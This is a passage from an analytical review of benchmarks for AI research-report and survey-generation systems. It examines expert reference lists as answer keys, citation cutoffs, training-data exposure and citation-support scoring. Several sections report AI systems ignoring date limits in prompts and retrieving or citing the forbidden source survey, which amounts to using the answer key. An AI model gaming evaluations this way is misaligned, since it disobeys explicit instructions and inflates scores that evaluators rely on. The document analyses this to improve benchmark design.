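3. Other experts writing on the same topic would cite mostly the same works.

If all three premises hold, a good report should cite those works too. The evidence largely supports the premise about knowledge and is mixed on the one about importance. It mostly contradicts the premise that experts would agree, although much of their disagreement comes from differences in scope.

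### Whether authors know the works they cite

Li and colleagues prefer published surveys to the work of recruited annotators, whose expertise varies. Survey authors generally know their field, but they may not have read everything they cite.

*Read before you cite!* (2002) used counts of misprinted citations to estimate that only about 20% of citing authors had read the original. If several papers give the same wrong page number for a work, most of their authors probably copied the reference from someone else's list. *Theory of citing* (2011), a later paper on the same method, found 196 misprinted citations to one famous paper but only 45 different misprints, so the other 151 repeated an existing error.

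That estimate is too uncertain to discredit survey authors. The method works only for famous papers, which collect enough misprints to count, and *Theory of citing* acknowledges that authors who make or copy misprints are less likely than other citers to have read the work. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, another follow-up, mentions a public debate about whether copying a reference means the citer hasn't read the paper. A researcher can read a paper and still copy its page numbers from another bibliography.

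Experts sometimes misdescribe the papers they cite, which is better evidence that their expertise has limits. *Engineering the Reproducible Literature Review Section for Scholarly Publications and Grant Applications* (Fu and Schneider, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which 25.4% of medical citations misrepresented their source. This is a reason to distrust some of what experts write about a paper, but the paper may still be the right one to cite.

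### Why authors cite

An author may cite a work because it shaped the research, to give credit, to persuade readers, or because other papers on the topic cite it. Only some of these reasons make the work important to a newcomer.

*Status drives how we cite* (2020) asked authors how much particular references had influenced their research choices. After excluding self-citations, it found that 53.6% of references had at most a minor influence. Citations to highly cited papers were about twice as likely as others to reflect a major influence. These results support the idea behind DeepScholar-bench's core-reference labels that some references matter much more than others. But a paper that had no effect on its citers' own research can still be useful in an overview of the field, so the results don't show that the less influential half of a bibliography is padding.

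*What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) reviews studies of citing behaviour published between 2006 and 2018. In one, general background was the leading reason authors gave for citing a paper, at 37.3%, ahead of concepts at 31.0% and methods or data at 13.4%. In another, 32 French chemists had purely social reasons for only 20 of 1,410 references. But in a study of 87 researchers, the leading reason was knowing the cited authors, at 24.16%. The last two results could both be right, because a researcher who needs one relevant paper and has five to choose from may well pick the one by someone they know. All three studies probably understate the less respectable motives, since few people would admit to citing a paper to please a reviewer.

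Persuasion is easier to detect from the citations themselves. Trinquart, Johns and Galea (2016), in *Why do we think we know what we know?*, analysed 2,156 citations among 269 reports on whether populations benefit from eating less salt. After adjusting for publication date, report type and journal impact factor, the odds of citing a report were 1.51 times as high if it had reached the same conclusion as the citing report. Salt is an unusually polarised subject, so this effect may be weaker elsewhere.

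### Human references against automatic rankings

In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (May 2026), Sahu, Charlin and Pal directly tested whether human reference lists are a sound standard. They built the dataset RollingEval-Jun25 from 250 computer science papers posted to arXiv in June 2025, after the training cutoff of every language model in the study. They compared the papers' own references with lists from automatic search and ranking.

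The search starts from the full text of a paper, with its citations and bibliography removed. A language model writes search queries, and a program collects the results and follows their references for up to three steps. One of three methods then ranks the candidates. "Qwen3" measures how similar in meaning each candidate's abstract is to the paper. "Debate" has a language model argue for and against citing each candidate before scoring it. The third method averages the two. The study also includes a plain search with no reference-following or ranking.

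To make the comparison fair, Sahu and colleagues matched the lists in length, so if a paper had 40 references, they took the top 40 from each ranking. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded every reference for relevance from 0 to 5. They multiplied each grade by 20 and counted a score of 60 or more as at least moderately relevant. The human lists contained 9,204 references, or about 37 per paper.

| Source of the list | Average relevance | Scoring 60 or more | Shares an author with the citing paper | Linked to it by one collaboration |
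|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 51.2 | 51.4% | 5.13% | 7.02% |
| Qwen3 | 62.4 | 86.0% | 2.05% | 5.36% |
| Debate and Qwen3 | 62.4 | 87.8% | 1.92% | 4.98% |
| Debate | 45.6 | 62.1% | 1.52% | 4.32% |
| Plain search | 17.3 | 2.3% | 0.09% | 2.65% |

Only about half of the references chosen by humans passed, compared with more than 85% of those from the two best rankings. Sahu and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should not treat human reference lists as a clean ground truth. They add that relevance is only one aspect of a good citation and recommend reporting it alongside recall.

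In the same study, only 16.8% of the top 20 papers in the Qwen3 ranking were in the authors' bibliography. If the judge's relevance scores are even roughly right, many of the remaining papers were on topic, but reference precision would count them all as incorrect.

### Objections to the relevance scores

Like DeepScholar-bench's judge, this one had only the title and abstract of each candidate, which puts references to methods and tools at a disadvantage. Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, scored 20 as a reference for a paper on fine-tuning models. PyTorch, a software library, also scored 20 as a reference for a paper on the safety of language models. Authors have good reason to credit the tools they used, and readers may need those references to reproduce the work.

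Sahu and colleagues accept that such citations are legitimate, but find it harder to defend human lists in which they make up nearly half of the references. This overstates their share, because most of the 48.6% of human references that failed scored exactly 40, the grade for papers that treat the citing paper's subject as a secondary element. These made up 38.2% of all human references, so only about 10% scored 0 or 20, as Adam and PyTorch did. With a pass mark of 40 instead of 60, about 90% of the human references would pass, compared with at least 98% for the two best rankings.

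The choice of measure can change whose references come out ahead. The Debate ranking had a larger share of references scoring 60 or more than the human authors' selections did, but its average relevance was lower.

The design of the comparison also favours the rankings. They selected candidates by comparing the paper's full text with each title and abstract, which is the same evidence the judge used, and the Qwen3 method explicitly looks for similarity in meaning. The human authors had other aims, so it isn't surprising that they did worse. *Good practices for a literature survey are not followed by authors* (2010) has a similar weakness. It compared citations with content overlap among 1,400 arXiv articles in genetics and complex networks, and concluded that authors do not choose references by similarity. The title implies that this is bad practice, but a bibliography of only the most similar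 papers would omit the sources for a paper's tools and many of its foundations.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the judge's grades against human ratings of the same references. They also excluded works that aren't on arXiv, and including them could raise or lower the human score.

The result is also hard to apply to the benchmarks, because it covers the whole bibliography of ordinary research papers. A paper's methods section cites software and datasets that its related-work section may not mention. *Should Citations be Counted Separately from Each Originating Section* (2019) found that introductions and background sections tend to cite some of the same works, and suggested that this is because either can contain the literature review. A test limited to those sections, or to survey articles, would probably give human references a higher score. Patel and colleagues'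 relevance grades suggest that the human disadvantage is much smaller in related-work sections, although their judge also read the human text.

### Self-citation and close colleagues

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether a preference for collaborators explains the low relevance scores. They describe 5.13% of human citations as going to direct collaborators, 2.5 times the rate of the Qwen3 ranking. But under their formula, this category contains papers that share an author with the citing paper, so it measures self-citation in a broad sense. Other papers by the authors' past collaborators are in the next category, where the difference is smaller, at 7.02% for human citations and 5.36% for the Qwen3 ranking.

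This preference explains almost none of the relevance gap. References that shared an author with the citing paper had an average relevance of 56.1, compared with 50.9 for references by the most distant authors. Removing both close categories would leave the human average at about 51. Researchers may cite themselves for credit, but they also tend to work on related problems for years, so their earlier papers are often relevant.

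Self-citation can be more common in other fields. Wallace, Larivière and Gingras (2011), in *A small world of citations?*, studied eight specialties over more than 50 years, also counting any shared author as a self-citation. The rate was about 20% in the natural and medical sciences and 10% in the social sciences and history. (The paper's abstract reverses these figures, but its main text and the earlier studies it discusses support this order.) Apart from self-citation, they found little tendency for researchers to favour people close to them in the collaboration network.

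If 5% to 20% of references are self-citations, a system that never cited the authors' own work could still reach a recall of 80% to 95%. Self-citation therefore can't explain why systems in ReportBench scored below 4%, or why the best coverage of core references in DeepScholar-bench was under 20%.

### How far independent reviews share references

The clearest test of whether experts agree is to compare several reviews of the same topic. Most available evidence comes from medicine and public health, where researchers who combine the findings of several reviews check how many studies those reviews share.

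Trinquart and colleagues compared ten systematic reviews on salt, which together included 48 studies. If one review included a study, the probability that another also included it was 27.0% (95% confidence interval 20.3% to 33.7%). For randomised trials, it was 15.0%. This measure is similar to reference recall, which suggests that one expert review on salt, scored against another, would typically get about 27%.

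The reviews also tended to include studies that agreed with their conclusions. Reviews that supported salt reduction had a 43.7% chance of including a given supportive study, compared with 23.0% for the other reviews. Reviews that contradicted it had a 41.5% chance of including a given contradictory study, compared with 14.4% for the other reviews. This doesn't prove that the reviewers were biased, because the evidence a review includes also shapes its conclusion. But a system scored against any one of these reviews would gain recall by favoring studies that agree with the review's conclusion, and could lose precision by citing opposing evidence.

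Much of the disagreement in other fields comes from differences in scope. Woodman, Thomas and Dickson (2012), in *How explicable are differences between reviews*, examined eight reviews they had judged similar enough to compare, all on community programmes to promote physical activity. Of the 28 studies in these reviews, 22 appeared in only one. They could explain why studies were missing from six of the eight reviews. The usual reason was that the review covered other outcomes or accepted only certain study designs.

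The breadth of the topic makes a large difference:

- *Barriers and facilitators to the implementation and adoption*, an overview of research on computerised support for clinical decisions, covered 30 reviews and 721 studies. Only one review included any given study in 85.3% of cases.
- *Identifying determinants of adherence to adjuvant endocrine therapy following breast cancer* covered 17 reviews and 215 papers. Almost half of the papers were in a single review, but 23% were in four or more.
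- *Exercise and physical activity for fatigue, disease activity and immune-inflammatory outcomes* looked at reviews on exercise for people with lupus, a much narrower question. The overlap was high to very high.

Three broad reviews of tobacco control among Indigenous peoples offer a closer parallel to general surveys. According to *Evidence for a comprehensive approach to Aboriginal tobacco control*, they included 170 references between them, of which 26 were in two reviews and six were in all three. These counts imply that a reference in one review had about a 21% chance of being in any particular one of the others, partly because one review listed many programmes with no available results. Of the 34 references in that review that did report results, one of the other reviews included 20 (59%) and the other seven (21%). So even without the most obvious difference in scope, agreement with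 a second expert team depended heavily on which team it was.

### Converting overlap into recall

Overviews of reviews usually report overlap as the *corrected covered area*, or CCA. If $c$ reviews include $r$ different studies, and $N$ is the total number of inclusions with repeats counted,

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{N-r}{rc-r}$$

CCA is 0 if no two reviews share a study and 100% if all of them include the same studies. For two reviews, it is the number of shared studies divided by the number of different studies in either. For example, two lists of 100 references that share 45 contain 155 different works, so their CCA is 45/155, or 29%. Scoring either list against the other would give a recall of 45%. In general, for two lists of equal length,

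$$\text{reference recall} = \frac{2 \times \text{CCA}}{1 + \text{CCA}}$$

By convention, a CCA above 15% counts as very high overlap. A CCA of 15% corresponds to a recall of about 26%, so two reviews could overlap heavily by researchers' standards and score as a poor match on a benchmark.

*Sentiment Analysis in Digital Spaces* (2023) reports an overall CCA of 0.3% across 37 reviews on a computing topic, the automatic detection of opinions and emotions in text. Many of these reviews covered different applications, such as hotel reviews or health, so low overlap was likely. The pair with the most overlap had a CCA of 28.7%, which would mean a recall of about 45% if the two reference lists were equally long.

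Given these figures, a second expert would be very unlikely to score near 100% on ReportBench or SurGE. The figures don't directly estimate the best score a system could get, because they count only the studies whose findings a review used, while a survey's bibliography also includes background works. Agreement could be higher for widely cited papers and lower for incidental ones.

They also suggest that the wording of a task affects how fair the comparison is. When a prompt names only a broad topic, the system has to guess the survey's scope. ReportBench's most detailed prompts specify much of that scope, so missing references are better evidence of a poor search with those prompts than with its one-sentence prompts.

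### Surveys and related-work sections

Whether an expert's references are a sound standard also depends on the kind of text they come from. A survey is meant to be broad, so a system that omits a whole line of research covered in the survey has probably left out something a newcomer should know. Researchers writing a related-work section have good reason to be more selective. They may discuss three rival methods at length because their own method improves on them, and leave out a fourth that a neutral overview would cover.

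Fu and Schneider argue that a literature review section should truthfully describe what is known, but that it must also justify its authors' own work, which gives them a strong incentive to cherry-pick. They contrast it with a systematic review, which tries to gather all the available evidence on a question and uses extra safeguards against bias. Their position paper makes a plausible argument about incentives but doesn't measure how often authors cherry-pick.

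This makes a missing reference harder to interpret when a benchmark uses related-work sections. The system may have overlooked an important paper, or it may have described the field more fairly than the authors did. But related-work sections are short, so each reference may be a more deliberate choice than the fifth or sixth citation for the same statement in a survey.

Systematic reviews state their inclusion criteria, so a benchmark that used them as answer keys could include those criteria in the prompt. This would remove many differences in scope, but the salt reviews show that it would not guarantee agreement on controversial topics, where experts also disagree about what should count as evidence.

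### The designers' replies

Su and colleagues defend an expert's reference list as a pragmatic proxy for expert consensus, and Patel and colleagues defend it as one reasonable list among possibly many. Neither group claims that it is the only correct list.

The overlap between reviews fits Patel and colleagues' position better. A single survey records the choices of one team. References shared by two or three independent surveys of a topic would be better evidence of consensus, but using only those would limit a benchmark to topics with several surveys and could exclude good but less familiar work.

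If other lists may be as good as the expert's, low recall is not enough to show that a report chose its sources badly, and the benchmark needs another way to assess papers outside the expert's list. DeepScholar-bench uses its relevance rate for this. SurGE partly solves the problem with its citation accuracy score, which automatically gives a paper full marks for relevance to the topic if the expert survey cites it. For other papers in the collection, a language model checks the title and abstract, so a system can also earn credit for works the expert left out.

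The practical defence is strongest when the aim is to compare systems. When an expert chooses one of several equally good papers, the choice raises some systems' scores and lowers others' more or less at random, and these effects tend to average out over 100 or 200 tasks. But if most experts share a habit, such as preferring famous papers, a system with the same habit will have an advantage on every task.

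Benchmark makers could take a second published survey on the same topic and score its bibliography as if an AI system had produced it. This would show how much ordinary disagreement between experts lowers the scores. ReportBench, SurGE and DeepScholar-bench do not report such a comparison, so readers cannot tell how far a low score is from the score another expert would get.

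## Publication dates, cutoffs and leaked answers

Two reviews of the same topic can also disagree because experts wrote them at different times. A benchmark always has a gap of this kind, since the expert finished the source review months or years before the AI system writes its report. This affects the scores in four ways:

- Newer work counts as a miss. Suppose the source review dates from March 2023 and a system's report has 40 references, 20 of them from after that date. None of those 20 can match, so reference precision cannot exceed 50%, however good the papers are.
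- The system may find the source review online and copy its references. If it lists 30 of them and nothing else, its precision is 100%, though it has done no literature search of its own.
- The language model may have seen the review during training. It could then reproduce some of the references or headings from memory, even if it cannot open the review.
- Older papers have had longer to gather citations. If a benchmark rewards highly cited sources, a paper from 2016 will usually beat an equally important one from last spring.

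Benchmarks underrate good reports when they penalize newer work and low citation counts, and they overrate weak systems that copy or remember answers. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### The safeguards in each suite

| Suite | Dates of the source texts | Limit on newer sources | Safeguard against copying | Safeguard against exposure in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReportBench | 2020 onwards | Date in the prompt | Prompt forbids citing the survey | None described |
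| DeepScholar-bench (June set) | April to June 2025 | Search tool drops later papers | Same date filter | Papers newer than Llama 4 |
| ResearchQA | Mostly the past decade | Date in the prompt; date-limited search for some systems | Survey removed from search for some systems | None described |
| SurGE | 2020 to 2024 | None described | Collection has no full texts | None described |

A date limit in the search tool is safer than one in the prompt, because the system cannot bypass it. Patel and colleagues dropped every search result that appeared after the paper in question, and for OpenAI's system they built a custom connection to arXiv that set the latest permitted date. This works only if the benchmark's makers control the search. Someone who tests a commercial product through its website, as in ReportBench, can only put the date limit in the prompt.

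Yifei and colleagues had to use both methods. They limited the search by date in the retrieval systems they assembled, but ran the commercial research products unmodified and gave the date only in the instructions.

Each record in SurGE's fixed collection includes a publication date, so a strict date limit would be easy to apply. Su and colleagues do not describe using one. Without a limit, a system writing on the topic of a 2020 survey may receive papers from 2023 among its 100 candidates, and none of these can raise its recall.

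### Date limits that systems ignore

Li and colleagues put a cutoff date in every ReportBench request, partly to stop systems from finding the source survey. Some models disregarded the date and retrieved the survey anyway, so Li and colleagues added a rule against citing it.

ReportBench sets its cutoff at the survey's most recent update, but authors may have collected their references long before then. If they finished searching in early 2024 and corrected the text in April 2025, a system is allowed to cite papers from the year in between, but each one will count as a miss.

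In ResearchQA, Yifei and colleagues found that about 30% of the sources that systems cited were newer than the question allowed. The true share may be higher because they counted by calendar year. For example, one sample answer responds to a question dated 2 October 2020 about shortening the training of BERT, a language model from 2018. The answer's first source has the impossible date 2011, which is probably the start of an arXiv identifier, where 2011 means November 2020. If so, the paper appeared after the cutoff, but a count by year would miss it.

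The newer sources made little difference to ResearchQA's scores. Coverage stayed within about 1.3% of the coverage for answers that kept to the date limit. Most rubric items concern content, and newer papers often repeat established facts from older ones.

Reference precision is much more sensitive to date violations. If 30% of a report's references are newer than the source survey, its precision cannot exceed 70%. OpenAI's product had a precision of 38.5% in ReportBench. If it broke the date limit as often as the systems in ResearchQA did (30%), about 55% of its eligible references matched the survey's (38.5/70). This is only an illustration, because the 30% comes from other systems and other questions, but part of a low precision score may reflect references that broke the date limit rather than a poor choice of papers.

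### Copying from the source review

Li and colleagues added a rule to ReportBench that gives the survey's full title and forbids the system from referring to it. The title makes the survey easier to find, and a system could still read it, copy references from it and leave it out of its own reference list.

The published scores suggest that wholesale copying was rare in July 2025. OpenAI's reports each matched about four of the survey's references and Gemini's about five, so neither product can have copied more than that on average. A report that took all ten of its references from the survey would have had a precision of 100%, far above any system's score.

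Yifei and colleagues looked for copying more directly. They removed the source surveys from the search results of the retrieval systems they controlled. For other systems, they checked whether the survey's title appeared in the answer's references. These are the results for the four leading research systems, all from 2025.

| System | Answers that cite the source survey | Coverage when it is not cited | Coverage when it is cited |
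|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | 30% | 71.3% | 68.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | 28% | 74.8% | 71.9% |
| Perplexity sonar-deep-research | 21% | 74.5% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 2% | 66.9% | 68.5% |

Three of the four systems cited the survey on which the question was based in at least a fifth of their answers. Among the 13 systems that cited source surveys at all, eight scored higher on those answers and five scored lower, with an overall gain of about 1.1%. Yifei and colleagues conclude that the advantage is small for current systems, and advise future evaluations to keep checking for such citations and to block the surveys where possible.

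The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the table compares answers to different questions. Claude and OpenAI's system scored about three points lower when they cited the survey, but finding the answer is unlikely to have hurt them. They may have found the survey more often on questions that were difficult for other reasons, which could hide a real benefit. The check also misses any system that read the survey without citing it. Running the same questions with and without access to the survey would provide much clearer evidence.

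The effect could be large in a benchmark that matches references, even if it is small in ResearchQA. Many of ResearchQA's rubric items do not come from the survey, and its short answers have room for only a little of what a system finds. In ReportBench, a system that opens the survey gets the whole answer key and can paste it into its report. SurGE is much safer, because a system that found the source survey in SurGE's collection would not see the survey's bibliography.

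### Reviews in the training data

Blocking a review during the search does not help if the model was trained on it. Patel and colleagues therefore chose papers too new to be in the training data of their main open model, Llama 4, which Meta released on 5 April 2025. They also used only the first arXiv version of each paper, because a version from May 2025 could be a revision of a paper that had been online since 2024 and that the model might have been trained on.

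This was a good safeguard for the models of mid-2025, but any model whose training data extends beyond June 2025 may have seen all 63 papers. A high score from such a model would therefore be harder to interpret than the same score in 2025.

SurGE's threshold of 20 citations favours influential surveys, which are more likely to be in a model's training data because researchers tend to link to, summarise and repost the surveys they cite. The threshold probably also favours surveys from early in the 2020 to 2024 range, since a survey from late 2024 had little time to collect 20 citations. TaxoBench's surveys are also highly cited, so it probably has the same problem.

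It is unclear how much this exposure raises scores. The low recall in SurGE suggests that the models were not reproducing whole bibliographies from memory, but they also had to work from the papers they received. In ResearchQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's high score without search could come from memory of the surveys or of other texts that contain the same facts.

Knowing which paper introduced a method helps human experts write good surveys, and there is nothing wrong with a model having learned it. But recalling one author's reference list doesn't help someone who asks about a topic that has no survey yet. A benchmark could help distinguish this recall from broader knowledge of the literature by comparing a model's scores on reviews from before and after the end of its training data, with the topics matched as closely as possible. ResearchQA's surveys cover enough years to make this feasible for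 some models.

### Citation counts and the age of sources

A paper's age matters most for document importance, the DeepScholar-bench measure that compares the median citation count of a report's sources with that of the expert's sources. If the expert's sources have a median of 500 citations and a system cites very recent papers with a median of 5, the system scores 5/500, or 0.01, even if each of those papers is the best on its subject.

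Suppose the expert's typical source is ten years old and has 500 citations, while the system's is three months old and has 5. A score based on total citations would be 0.01, but one based on citations per year would be 0.4, because the sources have gathered 50 and 20 a year. Yearly rates would remove much of the penalty for citing new work, though they can still understate new papers, which often collect few citations in their first months.

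The score also depends on when someone calculates it. If both groups of papers keep gathering citations at their current rates, the medians will be 25 and 550 a year later, and the same report will score about 0.045, more than four times its earlier score.

On the June 2025 set, every system except OpenAI's scored between 0.006 and 0.026. Scores this low would be expected if the systems cited mostly recent papers, but also if they cited obscure old ones. Patel and colleagues do not report how old the cited sources were, and their conflicting figures for the human baseline make the scores even harder to interpret.

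The restriction to arXiv's search tool probably also contributes. The tool matches papers to the words of a query and doesn't rank them by citations, so a famous paper has no built-in advantage over an unknown one with a similar abstract. Patel and colleagues tested two web search services, Parallel and Tavily, as replacements in their own pipeline.

| Search tool | Document importance, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | Document importance, Llama 4 |
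|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Parallel | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Tavily | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The scores rose by two-thirds or more but stayed below 0.02, so arXiv's search tool explains only a small part of the gap between the systems and the experts. The test doesn't show what would happen with a wider literature, because the scoring still counted only links to arXiv.

A shortage of well-cited papers on arXiv is not a convincing explanation either. The arXiv references in the human sections had a median of 36 citations, compared with 31 for all references in those sections. OpenAI's system also reached 0.124 while searching only arXiv, so better-cited papers were available there than most of the other systems found.

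### What a cutoff gives up

Most people who ask for a survey of research want the current literature. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) surveyed professionals, academics and everyday users about what they would ask a deep research system, and found that a large share of the requests needed up-to-date searches.

A benchmark with an old cutoff tests a different task from surveying current research. One of ReportBench's sample requests is for research on how self-driving cars locate themselves with laser scanners, using only papers from before November 2020. Li and colleagues collected the reports in July 2025, so an ideal report would have left out more than four and a half years of work. A customer who hadn't asked for that limit would rightly call the report out of date. Tuning products to score well on such requests may make them better at obeying date limits without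 making them better at covering a field as it stands.

Older literature is also easier to find because later papers cite it, and lectures, blog posts and other surveys explain it. A paper from last month has had little time to be cited or explained, so a good score on a benchmark with an old cutoff is weak evidence that a system can find new work.

Banning the source review has a similar drawback. Finding a recent expert survey on the exact topic is one of the most helpful things a research system can do in ordinary use, and a sensible researcher would start there, but benchmark designers have to forbid it to protect the answer key.

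LiveResearchBench avoids the cutoff by not using an old review as its answer key. When a task depends on the date, such as a request for a history of artistic styles up to the present, the prompt contains a placeholder that the tester replaces with the test date. LLM judges then use checklists to assess whether the report covers what was requested. For example, one item for a market report is whether it gives the size of the market in 2024 and 2025. Items like this remain usable as the facts change, but they don't test whether a report includes the papers an expert would consider essential. Creating the 100 tasks took over 1,500 hours of human work, or about 15 hours each.

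### Refreshed test sets

Regularly replacing the source texts reduces several of these problems, and this is the main attraction of DeepScholar-bench. If a benchmark uses papers from the last few months, most models will not have trained on them, and the cutoff will be close to the present.

Changing the papers between editions makes scores from different editions impossible to compare directly. The o3 search agent's reference coverage fell from 0.165 on the June set to 0.078 on the November set, although the model was the same. A new system that scored 0.12 on the November set would look worse than o3 did in June, but its score would be about 50% higher than o3's on the same papers.

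The remedy is to rerun some older systems on every new edition, as Patel and colleagues did with four configurations. This can become expensive. OpenAI's system, which was not one of the four, cost $5.02 and took 630 seconds per report in the June tests. At that rate, the 200 queries of the November set would cost about $1,000 and take 35 hours if run one at a time. Rerunning older systems may also become impossible, since companies withdraw old models.

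The two editions also cover different subjects, which may explain part of the fall in coverage. Keeping the same mix of subjects in each edition would make the comparison much more reliable, and benchmark designers could still add new fields as a separate set with its own scores.

Benchmarks based on survey articles are harder to refresh. There are far fewer surveys than ordinary papers with a related-work section, and the usual signs of quality take time to appear. SurGE's threshold of 20 citations rules out nearly every survey new enough to be missing from a recent model's training data. Without the threshold, SurGE would rely more on its annotators to recognise a good survey before other researchers had used it. DeepScholar-bench is less affected because authors sometimes post a paper after a conference has accepted it, so even a first version can come with evidence of peer review.

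## Citation habits, report length and support for claims

Two systems can find the same papers, describe them equally well and still get different scores, because one links a source to every sentence and the other lists its sources at the end. A report's form affects how many of the expert's references a program can match and how many of the report's statements seem to have a source.

### One paper's route to a match

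The paper that introduced SurGE shows how a correct citation can go missing. Su and colleagues published it at a conference in July 2026 as *SurGE: A Benchmark and Evaluation Framework for Scientific Survey Generation*. Patel and colleagues had already cited the August 2025 preprint, which was called *Benchmarking Computer Science Survey Generation*. Suppose that a survey lists the paper under its old title and an AI report cites the conference version. ReportBench would process the citation in six steps:

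1. A program collects every web address in the report. If the report names the paper in a formal bibliography without a link, the citation is lost here. Li and colleagues chose links because most deep research products cite web pages that way.
2. The program standardises the addresses and removes duplicates. The preprint and the conference version have different addresses, so a report that links to both may appear to cite two papers.
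3. It downloads each page. A paywall or a dead link means that it can't read the title. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of commercial search and research products, had a page reader fail on about 15% of addresses.
4. A language model decides whether the page is a scholarly article. It would probably reject a link to SurGE's code repository, even though the repository is where a reader can get the benchmark.
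5. The model extracts the title, and any mistake here carries over to the last step.
6. A program looks for the title in the survey's bibliography. SurGE's old and new titles share little beyond the words "survey generation", so the match would probably fail. Li and colleagues do not describe a rule for papers that have changed their titles.

A system that links to arXiv, where every page is free to read, should lose fewer citations this way than one that links to journals. Li and colleagues do not report how many correct citations their program misses, so it is unclear how much of the low recall comes from these misses.

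Other projects have tried to make individual steps more reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) extracts citations with an ordinary parser instead of a language model. This avoids the model's mistakes but works only on reports in Markdown, a common text format. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) first looks for a cited paper's abstract in structured databases. If that fails, it has a language model search the web, warning it that the title may be paraphrased and that the work may exist as a preprint, journal article, thesis or technical report. This kind of looser search would probably find SurGE under either title, but it is also more likely to match the wrong paper.

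### Works outside the collection

A citation can also fail because the work is missing from the benchmark's collection. SurGE's collection lacks about 30% of the expert references, and most of the missing ones appeared in closed-access journals or other restricted venues. Su and colleagues classify any citation outside their collection as a hallucination (a reference the system made up) and score it zero, even if the paper exists.

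Under this rule, those missing expert references would also count as hallucinations. An expert survey could score no more than about 70% for citation relevance, even if every citation were genuine and on topic. The rule does less harm in SurGE's own experiments, because each system receives 100 papers from the collection and has little reason to cite anything else. It would be very unfair to a product that searches the live web and cites a standard textbook.

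DeepScholar-bench is more lenient about missing works, because its reference coverage excludes the human references that are not on arXiv, about 37% of the total. But Patel and colleagues count only arXiv links, so a system gets no credit for linking to the journal version of a core reference, even if the same paper is on arXiv.

ReportBench's answer key includes works that are not on arXiv. This better matches how researchers cite, but works outside arXiv are more often behind paywalls.

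### SurGE's citation-accuracy score

SurGE also checks whether each citation suits its place in the text. Su and colleagues use a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They use it to test three statements against the cited paper's title and abstract: that the paper is relevant to the survey's topic, that it is relevant to the section, and that it supports the sentence citing it.

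A citation gets 1 if the abstract implies the statement, 0.5 if the model judges the abstract neutral and 0 if the abstract contradicts the statement. Papers in the expert's bibliography automatically get full marks at the topic level, but not at the section or sentence level. The score for each level is the average over all citations in the survey.

| System | Topic | Section | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
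| Simple pipeline, Qwen2.5-14B | 28.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Simple pipeline, GPT-4o | 45.3% | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| Simple pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | 40.6% | 41.2% |
| AutoSurvey, Qwen2.5-14B | 36.2% | 49.4% | 48.7% |
| StepSurvey, Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| SurveyForge, Qwen2.5-14B | 47.2% | 46.5% | 47.7% |

Giving neutral citations half a mark makes these figures hard to interpret. An abstract on an unrelated subject usually neither implies nor contradicts a sentence, so even a badly chosen citation could get 0.5. AutoSurvey's 48.7% could mean that about half of its citations support their sentences, or that nearly all of them are neutral. Su and colleagues do not publish the breakdown that would show which is true.

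AutoSurvey's scores also look odd, since its citations did much better on individual sentences than on the overall topic. A paper that supports a sentence in a survey should normally be relevant to the survey's topic too. The inference model's scores may depend on how each statement is worded, and if so, the three columns are not on the same scale. Su and colleagues do not report comparing citation accuracy with human judgements.

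### Support and overlap

SurGE's topic score partly rewards agreement with the expert's bibliography, but such agreement does not show that a source supports the sentence citing it. A report can cite a paper from the expert's list for a claim the paper contradicts, or cite an obscure paper accurately.

Checking that a cited paper exists doesn't establish that it supports the claim either. *MagTrace* (2026) studied how AI systems report the magnetic order of materials from the scientific literature. When a model answered from memory, 21 of its 122 citations to real papers with an abstract (17%) had an abstract that contradicted the claim. The figure was 5% when the model could run a single search and 7% for a full research agent.

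Support can also be high when overlap is low. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* found that its small model supported at most about 58% of its cited claims, and it recommends reporting support and recall together. It describes a system with high support and low recall as "confidently citing the wrong things". That goes too far, because a source outside the expert's list may be just as good. But reporting both scores is sensible, because readers can't tell from the support score alone whether the system found the main papers.

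### ReportBench's statement checks

Li and colleagues check cited and uncited statements separately. For a cited statement, GPT-4o finds the most relevant passage on the linked page and judges whether it supports the statement. The *match rate* is the share of cited statements that pass.

For uncited statements, GPT-4o extracts factual claims that are not common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash then each search the web and judge every claim three times, and the majority of the six verdicts decides whether the claim is correct.

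The last column below gives the share of all extracted statements that had a supporting citation. This share is not in the paper and was calculated from the average counts.

| System (July 2025) | Cited statements per report | Match rate | Uncited statements per report | Uncited statements judged correct | All statements with a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 88.2 | 78.87% | 38.9 | 95.83% | 55% |
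| Gemini Deep Research | 96.2 | 72.94% | 49.6 | 92.21% | 48% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search | 14.93 | 73.67% | 17.07 | 92.64% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 6.58 | 59.24% | 9.35 | 96.08% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 12.1 | 44.88% | 11.5 | 98.52% | 23% |
| o3 with search | 16.16 | 31.43% | 11.51 | 82.22% | 18% |

OpenAI's product and o3 had almost the same reference recall, but the product's match rate was two and a half times as high. Li and colleagues suggest that the product has an extra writing stage that keeps the text closer to its sources. A benchmark that used only reference matching would have missed this difference, the largest between the two systems.

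The match rate excludes uncited statements. Claude 4 Sonnet scored slightly higher than Gemini Deep Research on this measure, but cited fewer than half of its statements, while Gemini cited about two-thirds. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how research agents revise their reports, therefore gives both the share of linked claims that are supported and the share of all claims that are supported. A system could raise the first share by citing only its safest claims, but this would not raise the second.

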